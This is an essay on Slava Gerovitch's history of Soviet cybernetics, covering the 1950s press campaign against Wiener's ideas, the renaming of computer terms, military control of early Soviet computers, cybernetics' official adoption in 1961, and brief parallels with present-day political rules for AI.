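# Slava Gerovitch's history of Soviet cybernetics and what it suggests about ideology, computing and talk of AI

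## Gerovitch, Wiener and the changing fortunes of Soviet cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it and set out its ideas in a 1948 book. Soviet newspapers and philosophers denounced it in the early 1950s as a capitalist pseudoscience. Soviet mathematicians defended it after Stalin's death in 1953, and in 1961 the Communist Party's programme listed it among the sciences that would help build communism. By the end of the 1960s it had become a fashion with little substance left.

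Later writers on these reversals start from the work of Slava Gerovitch, a historian of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Gerovitch comes from Moscow, where he studied applied mathematics and in 1991 completed a dissertation on research programmes in artificial intelligence. During the 1990s he did archival research for Loren Graham, the American historian of Soviet science. He earned a second doctorate at MIT in 1999 with a thesis on the Soviet remaking of cybernetics, and published a book on the subject in 2002. He has since written on the Soviet space programme and the culture of Soviet mathematics.

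Gerovitch (2002), in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*, argues that Soviet cybernetics was a social movement as well as an intellectual trend. Its followers treated computer simulation as a method for solving problems of every kind and cybernetic vocabulary as a language of objectivity and truth. They used both to challenge the existing order in science, and then in economics and politics. Gerovitch ties the rise and fall of cybernetics to changes in scientific language and method, power relations among scientists, and the political role of scientists and engineers in Soviet society, rather than to the success of its theories.

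### Feedback and Wiener's warnings

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which means using information about the result of an action to control what happens next. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, measures the temperature of the room and switches on the heater if the room is colder than that. When the room reaches 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the heater off. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error.

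Feedback devices were not new in 1948. A writer in Time's *Science* pages, reporting on Wiener's book, pointed out that James Watt had invented the governor for steam engines in 1788 and that thermostats had been around for decades. Wiener and his colleagues added the claim that the same feedback loop regulates living bodies and societies. They borrowed the word homeostasis from physiology, where it means the steady state that an organism maintains by constant correction, and applied it well beyond that field. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1961) recalled that his notions of information and control had once been "novel and perhaps even shocking", and worried that readers would now find them commonplace.

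Wiener had misgivings about automatic machinery from the start, as Gerovitch describes in an essay for Baltic Worlds, *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009). Wiener regarded it as both "threat and promise" because it could bring more plenty than humans had ever known, or a worse social ruin. He expected a second industrial revolution, with factories that ran without human hands, and said it was bound to devalue the human brain.

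That last remark is often quoted without its qualification. In the longer passage in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener limits it to the brain's "simpler and more routine decisions". He argues that no American labourer with a pick and shovel can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and that the new machines would devalue routine judgment in the same way. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had survived the first industrial revolution, but a person of average attainments or less would have nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy.

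In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener predicted an abrupt end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He did not see this as simply a loss. In the long run, he thought, it might give people leisure for a full cultural life, or it might bring more of the kind of culture that radio and film had mostly produced so far, which he considered trivial. Some fifteen years after *Cybernetics*, he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural".

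Wiener's politics followed from the same idea. A society can correct itself only if information about the results of its actions reaches the people who act. He therefore considered control over the means of communication the most effective force pushing a society out of balance, and he saw it on both sides of the Cold War. He wrote that Russia had its Berias and America its McCarthys, referring to Stalin's secret police chief and the senator who led the hunt for American communists. He also did not trust the free market to find an equilibrium. His friend Dirk Struik summed up his view of capitalism and communism as a plague on both houses. Gerovitch finds it ironic that both sides then became fascinated with cybernetics, partly for its promise and even more, he thinks, from fear that the other side would turn it into a weapon.

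### Newspeak, cyberspeak and CyberNewspeak

Gerovitch describes the history of Soviet cybernetics as a contest between two languages that eventually merged. He calls one of them *newspeak*, after the language in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) that a totalitarian state designs to make dangerous thoughts hard to express. Gerovitch uses the word to mean the value-laden official language of Soviet public life. *Newspeak and Cyberspeak* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2023) draws examples from his book. "Marxism" was always a term of praise, while "idealism", "metaphysics" and "formalism" were always terms of blame. Formalism was originally a neutral name for David Hilbert's approach to mathematics. It became an accusation during a debate over Marxist philosophy in 1930, and *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, later used it against the music of Shostakovich. Readers could tell from a typical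 phrase like "formalist perversion" that someone had done wrong, but not from the words alone what that person had done.

In Gerovitch's account, this vagueness let skilled speakers manipulate newspeak to shift the limits of what was permitted. That made it more useful to its speakers than the language Orwell imagined, which would have confined them.

*Cyberspeak* is Gerovitch's name for the common vocabulary of the cyberneticians. It took shape among Wiener and his colleagues, above all at ten meetings sponsored by the Macy Foundation between 1946 and 1953, where mathematicians and engineers met physiologists, psychologists, linguists and social scientists. They took homeostasis from physiology, goal and behaviour from psychology, feedback from control engineering, entropy from thermodynamics, and signal and noise from communication engineering. They then extended each term to organisms,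 machines and societies, producing phrases such as "man as an information source". Gerovitch calls the result a rather chaotic mixture of mathematical models and appealing metaphors. He explains that it held together because the same mathematics did apply in several places, for example to feedback in control engineering and to noise reduction in communications. The problem with such a language is that a speaker can move from a shared equation to a mere figure of speech without changing vocabulary.

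*CyberNewspeak* is the official language that formed when the two blended. Gerovitch's example is "the scientific management of society". A cybernetician could use the phrase to mean a research programme that modelled society as a system and measured its flows of information, but in an official speech it could flatter the people who already managed society.

### The sequence of events

| Date | Event |
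|---|---|
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* in the United States |
| 1950 | Attacks begin in the Soviet press |
| 1953 | Stalin dies |
| 1955 | A leading Soviet philosophy journal prints the first public defences |
| 1956 | Khrushchev denounces Stalin's crimes and, at the same Party congress, calls for fully automatic factories |
| June 1960 | Wiener visits the Soviet Union |
| October 1961 | The Party includes cybernetics in its new programme |
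| 1964 | Brezhnev replaces Khrushchev |
| Late 1960s | Cybernetics becomes a shallow fashion and passes into the language of state management |

Historians divide this sequence into different periods. In *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012), the media historian Benjamin Peters summarises Gerovitch's scheme as three official attitudes: rejection under Stalin (1948–53), enthusiasm under Khrushchev (1955–64), and service to the status quo under Brezhnev (1964–80). Peters splits the middle period at 1959 to separate the years when scientists were still rehabilitating cybernetics from those when they openly promoted it.

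Gerovitch and Peters also differ on the pace of the change. Gerovitch writes that cybernetics was "quickly rehabilitated" once Khrushchev relaxed political controls. Peters finds that hostile articles kept appearing through the 1950s, well after the defence of 1955. Both can be right if the dates mark when scientists could safely defend cybernetics in print, rather than when its opponents stopped attacking it. The end of the movement is also hard to date. By about 1970 it had lost its drive for reform, and plans for a national computer network were making no progress, but officials kept using its vocabulary for another decade. According to Peters, cybernetics was flourishing in the Soviet Union in 1964, the year Wiener died, when Western academics had already tired of it.

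### Language as historical evidence

Gerovitch reads scientists' philosophical and political statements as tactical, and asks what a speaker could gain by choosing particular words, such as freedom to pursue a line of research or protection from a rival. He calls the recurring patterns discursive strategies. He then compares the public texts with archival documents, interviews and memoirs to see whether scientists talked the same way in private and what their institutes were doing at the time.

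Gerovitch (2001) opens *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, his article on early Soviet computers, with a good example from March 1954. The Mathematical Institute in Moscow was preparing a survey of all of mathematics, and its philosophy seminar, which was meant to instil correct principles in the staff, met to discuss the draft introduction. One participant wanted less credit for American mathematicians, arguing that America no longer had any progressive science. Another objected that most American mathematicians came from ordinary folk and did not represent the monopolistic bourgeoisie. They disagreed about whether to acknowledge foreign work, but both argued in terms of class and progress.

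A historian can use a record like this to establish what people could say in a given year and which arguments they expected to succeed, but their motives are harder to establish. The man who spoke up for the Americans may have believed in their humble origins, or he may have wanted to keep good mathematics in the book and used the only acceptable argument for it, and the minutes would look the same either way. Memoirs and interviews help a little, though people recalling the Stalin years after the regime has changed have reasons to remember themselves as quiet dissenters.

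Claims about causes are even harder to establish. Gerovitch holds that Soviet computer specialists, by keeping their distance from cybernetics, confined their machines to mathematical physics and ruled out modelling living things and societies. Over the same years, work on nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and anti-missile defence took up nearly all the available computing capacity. Either pressure alone might have produced the same narrow range of uses. Gerovitch says they worked in combination, which seems right, but nothing in the speeches or the minutes shows how much each contributed. A stronger test would be to find an institute that had spare machine time but whose staff still refused, on ideological grounds, to simulate an organism.

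Other historians have explained much the same events differently. Soviet genetics fell to a political campaign in 1948, while Soviet physics escaped one in 1949. Nikolai Krementsov attributes the contrast to each discipline's value to the Cold War, and Alexei Kojevnikov to the physicists' skill, or luck, in the political games of Stalinism. Paul Josephson thinks such reversals came from the arbitrariness of the system itself. Gerovitch writes cautiously that the atomic bomb "may have played" a decisive part in protecting the physicists.

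His argument is somewhat stronger when he compares the Soviet Union with the United States. He finds that scientists in both countries developed similar ways of talking about their work under Cold War pressure, and he therefore suggests that "Stalinist science" is better understood as one variety of Cold War science. If the same habits developed under two such different governments, they do not require a totalitarian state. But two countries are a small sample, and each was watching and copying the other.

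The book was well received. The American Association for the Advancement of Slavic Studies gave it an honourable mention for its Vucinich prize in 2003, and the prize committee praised its grasp of the science and the politics as well as its comparison with the United States. David Holloway of Stanford called it by far the best-informed account of its subject. Paul Edwards, then at the University of Michigan, valued it for what it shows Western readers about themselves. Holloway's and Edwards's comments are endorsements, which leave no room for criticism, and Gerovitch draws on both scholars' research. Later authors' reliance on the book is better evidence of its standing. Šekrst and Skansi take their account of both languages from it because, they write, there is almost no other research. They exaggerate, since they also cite Peters and a 1974 article by Holloway, but with so few other sources,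 any error or bias in Gerovitch's account is likely to be repeated in later work.

Peters calls Gerovitch's work "seminal" and builds on it, but where Gerovitch emphasizes a movement for radical reform, Peters is struck by how ordinary the episode was. The attacks, the careful defence, the alliances and the new institutions all followed patterns familiar from the rest of Soviet history, and the movement ended up reaffirming the power it had set out to reform. The two readings are compatible, because people with radical aims can follow familiar patterns, but on Peters's reading there is less reason to credit the language of cybernetics with special powers. He adds that Soviet science may have achieved more under Stalin, who funded it lavishly, than it did later under the banner of cybernetics.

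The phrase "Soviet cybernetics" is also open to question. In his introduction to *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*, a collection that includes a chapter by Gerovitch, the philosopher Yuk Hui (2024) thinks it futile to give cybernetics a nationality, since its founders meant it to be universal, even though every country that took it up had to fit it to local problems. He still recommends Gerovitch's book as a model for histories that look beyond a few American scientists. Hui regards artificial intelligence as a continuation of the cybernetic project but insists that cybernetics and today's AI belong to two different ages.

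## How political ideology decided what a Soviet computer could be

In September 1950 the mathematician Mikhail Lavrent'ev, director of the Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow, showed the staff photographs of a fast new American military computer. He told them that Soviet computing was 10 to 15 years behind and that they had five years to catch up. In December 1952 a leader of the institute's Party organization set a second task, to weed "metaphysics and idealism" out of mathematics and the natural sciences.

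Gerovitch sees two slogans behind these instructions. "Overtake and surpass" goes back to a February 1946 speech in which Stalin told scientists to outdo foreign science in the near future. "Criticize and destroy" dates from May 1952, when the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy promised to do this to reactionary foreign philosophy. Nobody could safely follow only one slogan. A scientist who borrowed from the West might face a charge of "kowtowing", and one who ignored Western work might seem to be holding Soviet science back on purpose. Officials made this worse because they tended to support a new idea only after the West had recognised it, yet also suspected that the West would never publish an idea worth having.

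Some scientists responded by translating theories into political language, which Gerovitch calls ideologization. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko did this in July 1948, in the speech that led to the defeat of Soviet genetics. He called Western genetics idealistic, reactionary and sterile, and called his own doctrine, that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired, materialistic and progressive. Stalin edited the speech himself, replacing "bourgeois" as a label for the rival theories with "idealistic" or "reactionary", and changing "Soviet" biology to "scientific" biology. Gerovitch thinks these edits shifted the debate from judging theories by social class to a contest between two ideologies, which suited the Cold War better.

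Defence physicists and many mathematicians took the opposite course, de-ideologization. They divided a Western theory into a technical core, which they declared neutral, and a philosophical shell, which they left for critics to attack. Aleksandr Aleksandrov defended mathematical logic this way in a popular science magazine in 1951 and 1952. He condemned the leading Western philosophies of mathematics as idealism but urged Soviet mathematicians to go on developing formal logic, arguing that its content did not depend on any social system.

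The weakness of this method was that physicists and philosophers could disagree about where the core ended and the shell began. Niels Bohr's principle of complementarity says that an electron's wave and particle behaviour cannot both appear in one experiment. Physicists wanted to keep this principle in the core of quantum theory, but militant philosophers put it in the shell, where they had the authority to reject it.

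### The press campaign

Time's cover for 23 January 1950 showed an early American computer, the Harvard Mark III, with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" Soviet journalists had quotas of anti-American material to fill. According to Gerovitch's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), Boris Agapov, science editor of the Literary Gazette, responded in May with an article mocking the American craze for thinking machines. Agapov wrote that capitalists dreamed of replacing workers and soldiers, who might refuse to serve them, with obedient robots. He also mocked businessmen for loving information the way American patients loved patent pills. He ridiculed Wiener without having read him, and the article never used the word cybernetics. Gerovitch thinks Agapov worked from that one issue of Time, possibly from little more than the cover.

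Libraries then withdrew Wiener's *Cybernetics*, and other writers took the article as a signal from above. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii published two attacks, in a 1951 collection called *Against the Philosophizing Henchmen of American and English Imperialism* and in the Literary Gazette in 1952. Gerovitch says Iaroshevskii had not read Wiener either and took most of his arguments from Agapov. Wiener was criticizing a society based on buying and selling when he said that computers would devalue the human brain. Iaroshevskii treated the remark as a wish and claimed that "semanticists-cannibals" concluded from it that most of humanity had to be exterminated.

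Other critics called cybernetics mechanistic for reducing living things to machinery, and idealistic because Wiener had said that information is neither matter nor energy. They also called it reactionary because it would replace class-conscious workers, and imperialistic because it helped to build automatic weapons. In Soviet philosophy, mechanism and idealism were opposite errors, but the critics accused cybernetics of both. In October 1953 the journal Problems of Philosophy ran a long attack signed "Materialist", and in 1954 the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* defined cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience.

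The campaign was loud but small, with only about ten attacks by the usual count. Shilov and Kitov (2021) reprint eight of them in *Анатолий Иванович Китов*, a collection about the military computing pioneer Anatoly Kitov.

### Whether anyone ordered it

In *Russian Scandals*, Gerovitch (2001) explains the campaign with a model from psychology. He begins with Frederic Bartlett, a young psychologist at Cambridge in 1913. Bartlett disliked testing memory with lists of nonsense syllables and wanted a method that took account of culture. Wiener, then eighteen and newly arrived at Cambridge with a Harvard doctorate, suggested a parlour game called Russian scandal, in which players pass a story along in whispers.

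Bartlett turned the game into an experiment, which he called serial reproduction. The first participant read a story or looked at a drawing and then reproduced it from memory. The second saw only that reproduction, and so on down the chain. The stories became shorter and more conventional, because people dropped what was strange to them and added what they expected. In one chain, a drawing of an owl had become a cat by the end.

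If Soviet critics worked like this, each writer read the previous one, lost some of the original and made the accusation a little worse, so nobody had to plan the campaign.

The historian of computing Valery Shilov disagrees. In *Reefs of Myths* (2014), he places the affair among the regime's ideological campaigns against one science after another. In his view, the central ideological press was giving an instruction when it printed these articles, and even a few were enough for readers to know they now had to treat cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience.

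The Party's propaganda department had demanded more anti-American material, and in March 1949 the Politburo told contributors to the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* to criticize bourgeois trends in science and technology. Neither order was about cybernetics, and Agapov seems to have chosen his target himself. For genetics, by contrast, historians have Stalin's own edits to Lysenko's speech. T-invariant (2023), a science news site, likewise stresses that the two sciences were condemned in very different ways. Iurii Zhdanov, who headed the Party's science department, later recalled that Stalin never opposed cybernetics, but as a former official he is not the best witness on this.

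Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР*, goes further and denies that philosophers ran a campaign at all. He is a Russian philosopher at the Institute of Philosophy, and the philosophers accused of running the campaign are his predecessors. He points out that Stalin died in March 1953 and that his successors were then fighting for power. He argues that nobody was there to order a national campaign and that a disciplined Party apparatus would not have started one on its own. He guesses that the new editor of Problems of Philosophy printed the "Materialist" article to make a mark. This is plausible for 1953 but doesn't explain the articles of 1950 to 1952, when Stalin was alive. Krushanov also repeats a story that a deputy of the computer designer Sergei Lebedev wrote the dictionary entry, but he got it from a book quoting an anonymous source, which is too weak to rely on.

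The attacks fit the Russian scandal model less well as time goes on, because they gained some detail, whereas Bartlett's chains lost it. In a 1952 article in Shilov and Kitov's collection, Iaroshevskii describes a machine in Philadelphia that checked its results by running two calculators side by side, and reasonably objects that two calculators with the same fault would give the same wrong answer. The philosopher Bernard Bykhovskii quoted Wiener's forecast that the average person would have nothing left to sell, and used it fairly accurately as evidence against capitalism. "Materialist" listed the American laboratories that built computers for the army and navy, citing the American writer Edmund Berkeley.

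These authors had American sources and chose how to use them. Repetition explains well how the campaign began and why it had the tone it did. It seems more likely that the later articles appeared because writers with a standing order to attack something American had found a target that others had already shown to be safe.

### Taking the human words out of computing

The critics attacked cybernetics but praised computers, which left the computer builders a way out. Iaroshevskii wrote that calculating machines were of colossal importance to science and technology, and credited Pafnuty Chebyshev, Aleksei Krylov and other Russian scientists with an outstanding part in developing machine mathematics. "Materialist" admired machines that did in minutes what took skilled mathematicians a week, and assumed that the machines never made mistakes. Both critics rejected the comparison with a brain.

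Computer specialists agreed with them, at least in writing. In 1952 Lebedev and Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician who worked on nuclear weapons and missiles, wrote a secret report on the state of the field. They noted that the "bourgeois press" often compared computers with the human brain and called such claims totally absurd. They reported that the United States had 11 large digital computers in operation and 10 more under construction, while the Soviet Union had three under construction, and they asked for urgent measures to close the gap. The remark about the brain may have been meant to please officials, since the public would not see a secret report.

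Specialists applied the same caution to their vocabulary, writing "storage" for "memory", "data" for "information" and "tracking device" for "servomechanism". In 1951 a colleague advised Lebedev to avoid the phrase "logical operations", because logic was a subject for philosophers. One scientist explained that "storage" or "depot" would mean the same as "memory" without allowing Wiener's analogies.

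Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding paper of information theory, came out in Russian as "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". Its editor called cybernetics the work of "philosophizing ignoramuses" who were casting a shadow on a theory of great scientific and practical importance. The editor of the 1952 translation of the American book *High-Speed Computing Devices* cut the comparisons between people and machines and said so in the preface. Such editing got books past the censor. Most Soviet translations of Western works on computing appeared within two years of the original, but Wiener's *Cybernetics* took ten.

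Gerovitch thinks this caution helped reduce the Soviet computer to a giant calculator, closed to biology and economics. But engineers can use new words for the same ideas without changing how they think. In his Nautilus article, Gerovitch himself says that computer specialists professed support for the campaign in their political classes, then went back to designing military control systems on cybernetic principles. People with security clearance could read Wiener in classified libraries. The cautious vocabulary did more harm to biologists and economists, who had no such access and would have learned about the computer from published work only as a calculating machine.

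### Secrecy and scarcity

The military would have taken most of the machines no matter what anyone called them. Lebedev's group of 12 designers and 15 technicians finished the first Soviet stored-program computer, the MESM, in Kiev in December 1951. The president of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences, a biologist, had seen little use for it and given little help. Mathematicians working on weapons came from Moscow to use it at once. In Moscow, Isaak Bruk's even smaller team built the M-1 "semi-legally", almost as a hobby, and Bruk let nuclear weapons designers use it first.

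By then the government had ordered two large machines. In a secret decree of January 1950, it told the Academy of Sciences to build one, the BESM, and the Ministry of Machine-Building to build a competing machine, the Strela. Both machines ended up being used mainly for weapons work.

In 1955 the Academy opened a nominally civilian computation centre. An allocation commission recommended reserving at least 20 per cent of machine time for unclassified science, but its members were defence researchers, who often divided the time among themselves. They still did not have enough, and Keldysh protested that 140 hours for his division in December 1955 was clearly insufficient and asked for at least 50 hours a week. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked there in the mid-1950s, remembered that the bomb designers used the BESM by day and the rocket designers by night, leaving perhaps five minutes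 for theoretical astronomy and half an hour for the chemical industry.

Secrecy excluded anyone who might have argued for a larger share. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, compiled entirely from published sources. The censors held it up for two years, and the Party then allowed it to appear only as a classified publication.

Some of this secrecy came from rivalry between agencies. The ministry in charge of the Strela may have been hiding its designs from the Academy as much as from the Americans. In 1951 Lavrent'ev complained to the Central Committee that a newspaper article made Soviet computing look ten years out of date, while the minister complained that the same article revealed too much. The minister won. The Soviet Union did not officially announce its digital computers until a conference in Darmstadt, West Germany, in October 1955,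 although Iaroshevskii had boasted of Soviet high-speed electronic calculating machines in a national newspaper in 1952.

The case that ideology itself limited the use of computers is strongest in biology and psychology, because the critics attacked the comparison between brains and machines that such research would have needed. It is weaker in economics. Agapov had ridiculed the idea of processing business information, but in 1953 "Materialist" wrote in the leading philosophical journal that computers were just as useful for complex economic and statistical calculations, and an economist could have cited that when applying for machine time.

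In 1954 two of Bruk's engineers, Mikhail Kartsev and Nikolai Matiukhin, asked for computers to be put to wider uses. Staff in their laboratory had read Wiener. Kartsev said he was less interested in military applications than in others, and Matiukhin argued that a socialist country had more reason than America to mechanize its planning. Neither seems to have suffered for it. In 1957 Kartsev went to work on computers for radar and Matiukhin on an air defence network, and both spent their careers in military computing. Bruk's laboratory began work on economic planning only in the late 1950s. Here military demand seems to explain the narrow use of computers better than ideology does.

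### The comparison with the United States

Gerovitch argues that the Cold War affected American science in similar ways. Soviet scientists moved the line between knowledge and ideology to suit their needs, and leaders of the US National Science Foundation likewise moved the line between "basic" and "applied" research. They stressed that basic science was apolitical when they wanted independence and that it was vital to defence when they wanted money. He cites the historian Jessica Wang, who found that American scientists under anti-communist pressure stopped arguing publicly about civil liberty and instead negotiated privately with government agencies.

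The survey of mathematics that the Moscow seminar argued over in 1954 was published in 1956 with a passage on the ideological crisis of mathematics under capitalism. When the American Mathematical Society published a translation a few years later, it kept the technical content but left out the sections criticizing capitalist mathematics, much as Soviet editors had done with the ideological content of American books.

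The comparison works less well for computers. In both countries, the armed forces paid for the first machines and much of the work was secret, but American computers soon spread to business and Soviet ones did not. Military money alone therefore cannot explain why Soviet computing stayed so narrow. One difference between the countries was Soviet hostility to cybernetics. Another, which Gerovitch also points out, was that American manufacturers could sell to anyone who would pay, while the Soviet state controlled who got a computer, so a Soviet factory manager with no ideological objection to computers still had nowhere to buy one.

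The penalties differed too. Gerovitch admits that Soviet administrative pressure was nothing like the American measures of withdrawing a security clearance or steering research grants. Wiener, for example, refused to do military research and went on publishing. Gerovitch calls his wider comparison tentative, and it can't be much more than that because he draws it from separate studies of the two countries.

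### Political demands on AI

Governments now make political demands on AI systems. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values". Under President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, US agencies may buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Chinese rule resembles the Soviet demand for ideological correctness. The American order is closer to de-ideologization, because it is based on the assumption that someone can separate neutral content from ideology, and officials must judge where the line falls.

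These are only resemblances. Gerovitch's work on the campaign appeared between 2001 and 2015, before either measure existed, so it does not directly support the comparison. The Soviet dispute was about what people could say about computers and use them for. The BESM's output was numbers, which nobody needed to censor, whereas the new rules are about what the machine itself writes. The American order also applies only to what the government buys, so a company can sell a different model to everyone else, which no Soviet designer could do.

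Official publications can also accept warnings about AI that Western researchers have made for years. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that runaway improvement could threaten human survival. In 1950 Agapov had dismissed American talk of thinking machines as a capitalist daydream, whereas the Qiushi essay presents the danger as real and as a problem for every government. It is hard to tell how far the essay speaks for the leadership. Readers of the Literary Gazette had the same difficulty with Agapov's article, which they assumed he had written on orders that he may never have received.

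## How a technical vocabulary became universal and then official

Cyberspeak consisted of several comparisons, including the one between brains and computers that Soviet critics rejected. Each began with engineering or mathematics that worked.

A servomechanism is a device that uses feedback to reach a set position. A gun turret, for example, keeps turning until it points where the gunner wants. Wiener and his colleagues described the body as a servomechanism because they saw the same process in a person picking up a pencil. The brain sends signals to the muscles, the eyes and muscles send back signals about where the hand is, and the brain corrects the movement.

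Cyberneticians described living things as reducers of entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder. Entropy tends to rise in a closed system, but an organism keeps itself in order for a time by taking in food and energy. They connected this idea to language through Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If a source chooses among messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, each message carries on average H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits of information. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and a toss of a coin that always lands heads carries none. Because the formula for entropy in physics has the same form, cyberneticians treated information as negative entropy. They also described a person talking as a source of coded signals in a noisy channel.

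The comparison of mind and computer came from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. They modelled the neuron as an element that either fires or does not, and showed that networks of these elements could carry out logical operations. Wiener defined memory as the ability to keep the results of past operations for later use. Šekrst and Skansi point out that this definition fits a nervous system and a machine equally well. By 1956 the philosopher Frank George had challenged readers of the journal Philosophy to name anything their wives could do that a machine could not do in principle.

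In his Baltic Worlds essay, Gerovitch explains that this language was appealing because it masked differences in the nature and scale of things. This let scientists use the same mathematics on all of them, and made biological, technical and social problems seem to have similar solutions.

### Heredity and a planned economy in the same terms

Soviet cyberneticians came to describe genes as "units of hereditary information" and economic planning as a giant feedback system. Both a gene and an economic plan can be measured in bits. DNA has four possible letters at each position. If all four are equally likely, each position carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a gene of 1,000 letters carries 2,000 bits. If a ministry must choose one of four equally likely output levels for each of 1,000 products, its plan also carries 2,000 bits. An engineer can calculate how long either message would take to send and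 how much repetition it would need to survive a given rate of copying errors.

Feedback works the same way. Suppose planners want an output of T, and each month they change production by k times the gap between T and current output x. Next month's output is x + k(T − x), and the gap is 1 − k times what it was. If k is 0.5, the gap halves every month. If k is more than 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to fix, so output swings more and more widely. A biologist could use the same equation for a cell that regulates how much of a protein it makes.

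The figure of 2,000 bits doesn't measure the messages' effects. Changing one letter of a gene may be harmless or fatal, and a mistake about bread matters more than a mistake about hats. The feedback equation also omits factory managers' incentives to misreport. If managers overstate output by a tenth, the planners stop correcting when the reports reach 100 tonnes, although real output is only about 91. A faulty sensor would cause the same error, but managers earn bonuses for high figures and can exaggerate more once the planners start to allow for it. The equation includes a target but not who should choose it.

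In "The Bandwagon", a short 1956 editorial, Shannon himself complained that information theory had become a fashion and that people were crediting it with more than it had achieved. He thought it might prove useful in biology or psychology, but only through the slow work of forming and testing hypotheses, not just by translating its words into a new field. Genetics met that standard in the 1960s, when biologists worked out which DNA letters stand for which parts of a protein. To meet it in economics, someone would have had to measure the delays and the false reports.

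### The defence of 1955

Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the secret library of a computer design bureau in 1951 or 1952. He drafted an article in its defence and took it to his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Liapunov. According to Peters, they then visited Sergei Sobolev at his country house to ask him to sign as well. Sobolev was a mathematician and deputy director of the institute that worked on the atomic bomb, which made him hard to attack. Nobody knows how much of the article Sobolev wrote.

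The editors of Problems of Philosophy agreed to print the article if the Party gave permission. Party officials told Kitov and Liapunov that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but not overnight, and that they should give some public lectures first. They lectured through 1953 and 1954, and the article appeared in August 1955.

Flores (2022) published an English translation in *Soviet Cybernetics*. The three authors compare information with energy. The concept of energy had let physicists see all of nature from one point of view and discard false theories such as perpetual motion, and the three expected a single measure of information to do something similar. They explain control as the use of small amounts of energy, carrying information, to direct large amounts. A telephone call can stop a factory, summon a fire brigade or congratulate someone on a holiday, and the energy in the wire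 does not determine which. This is a good argument for studying information separately from energy. But the number of bits does not determine the call's effect either, so their single measure could not account for it.

The authors chose their words carefully. Peters notes that they used "theory" six times in defining cybernetics, and reminded readers that they were comparing minds and machines only "from a functional point of view". They quoted Wiener directly just once, on information being neither matter nor energy, a remark critics had treated as proof of idealism. The authors presented him as a friend of materialism by pointing to the rest of the passage, where he says that materialism must accept this fact if it is to survive.

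They also turned the critics' suspicions against the critics' own position, suggesting that reactionaries abroad might have deliberately spread an idealistic version of cybernetics to put Soviet engineers off a valuable science. The philosopher Ernest Kolman, who defended cybernetics in the same issue, had used similar reasoning in a 1954 lecture. He argued that the enemy would hardly pay for institutes, congresses and magazines to discredit the physiologist Ivan Pavlov when cheaper propaganda was available. Kolman was a surprising ally because he had spent years attacking mathematicians for ideological errors and had supported Lysenko.

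The first Soviet defence of cybernetics, the 1955 article, already mixed technical language with newspeak. Most of it is technical, but the ending, which Peters quotes, is standard newspeak that calls on readers to unmask the hostile ideology of the capitalists. This conflicts with Šekrst and Skansi's claim, for which they cite Gerovitch's book, that the first Soviet cyberneticians refused to use newspeak and treated philosophy as irrelevant to their science. Sobolev did say, in line with that claim, that there are no idealistic or materialistic facts.

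### Old sciences under new names

In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral. It took in fields that had suffered under Stalin. Geneticists worked as "biological" cyberneticians and opponents of the Pavlov school as "physiological" ones. Structural linguists, who study language as a system of relations, became "cybernetic" linguists, and mathematical economics became "economic cybernetics".

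The new terms mattered most in genetics, which Lysenko's supporters, still backed by Khrushchev, called "Mendelism", after Gregor Mendel. The name had become an insult, and a biologist could avoid it by writing about the transmission of hereditary information. The new terms also made the disagreement clearer. Lysenko's doctrine that organisms inherit acquired traits implies a channel from the body back to the hereditary message, and an experimenter can look for such a channel.

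The same renaming resolved less of the dispute in physiology. Gerovitch points out that Pavlov's followers compared the nervous system to a telephone switchboard, while their cybernetic opponents compared it to a computer or servomechanism. Each side accused the other of reducing life to machinery but did not see its own comparison as mechanical.

Cyberneticians wanted to go further and restate all scientific knowledge as computer models. They expected a precise language to replace the vague, ideological one of the life and social sciences and leave no room for dogma. But they could not agree on a precise definition of cybernetics itself. Andrei Kolmogorov based it on information, Liapunov on set theory, and others on algebraic logic or networks of probable causes. In 1958 Kitov, Liapunov and Sobolev listed four definitions. Igor Poletaev, who had written a book on the subject, complained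 in 1964 that cybernetics was turning into a "science of sciences" with no subject of its own. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovskii used the word as a synonym for a mess, and called it "a complete cybernetics" when he put a letter in the wrong envelope.

### Becoming official

In October 1961, just before the Party congress that adopted the new programme, the Council published a volume titled *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. In it, Kitov described the Soviet economy as a complex cybernetic system with an enormous number of connected control loops. In the programme, the Party promised to use cybernetics and computers widely in industry, research, planning, accounting and management, and newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism".

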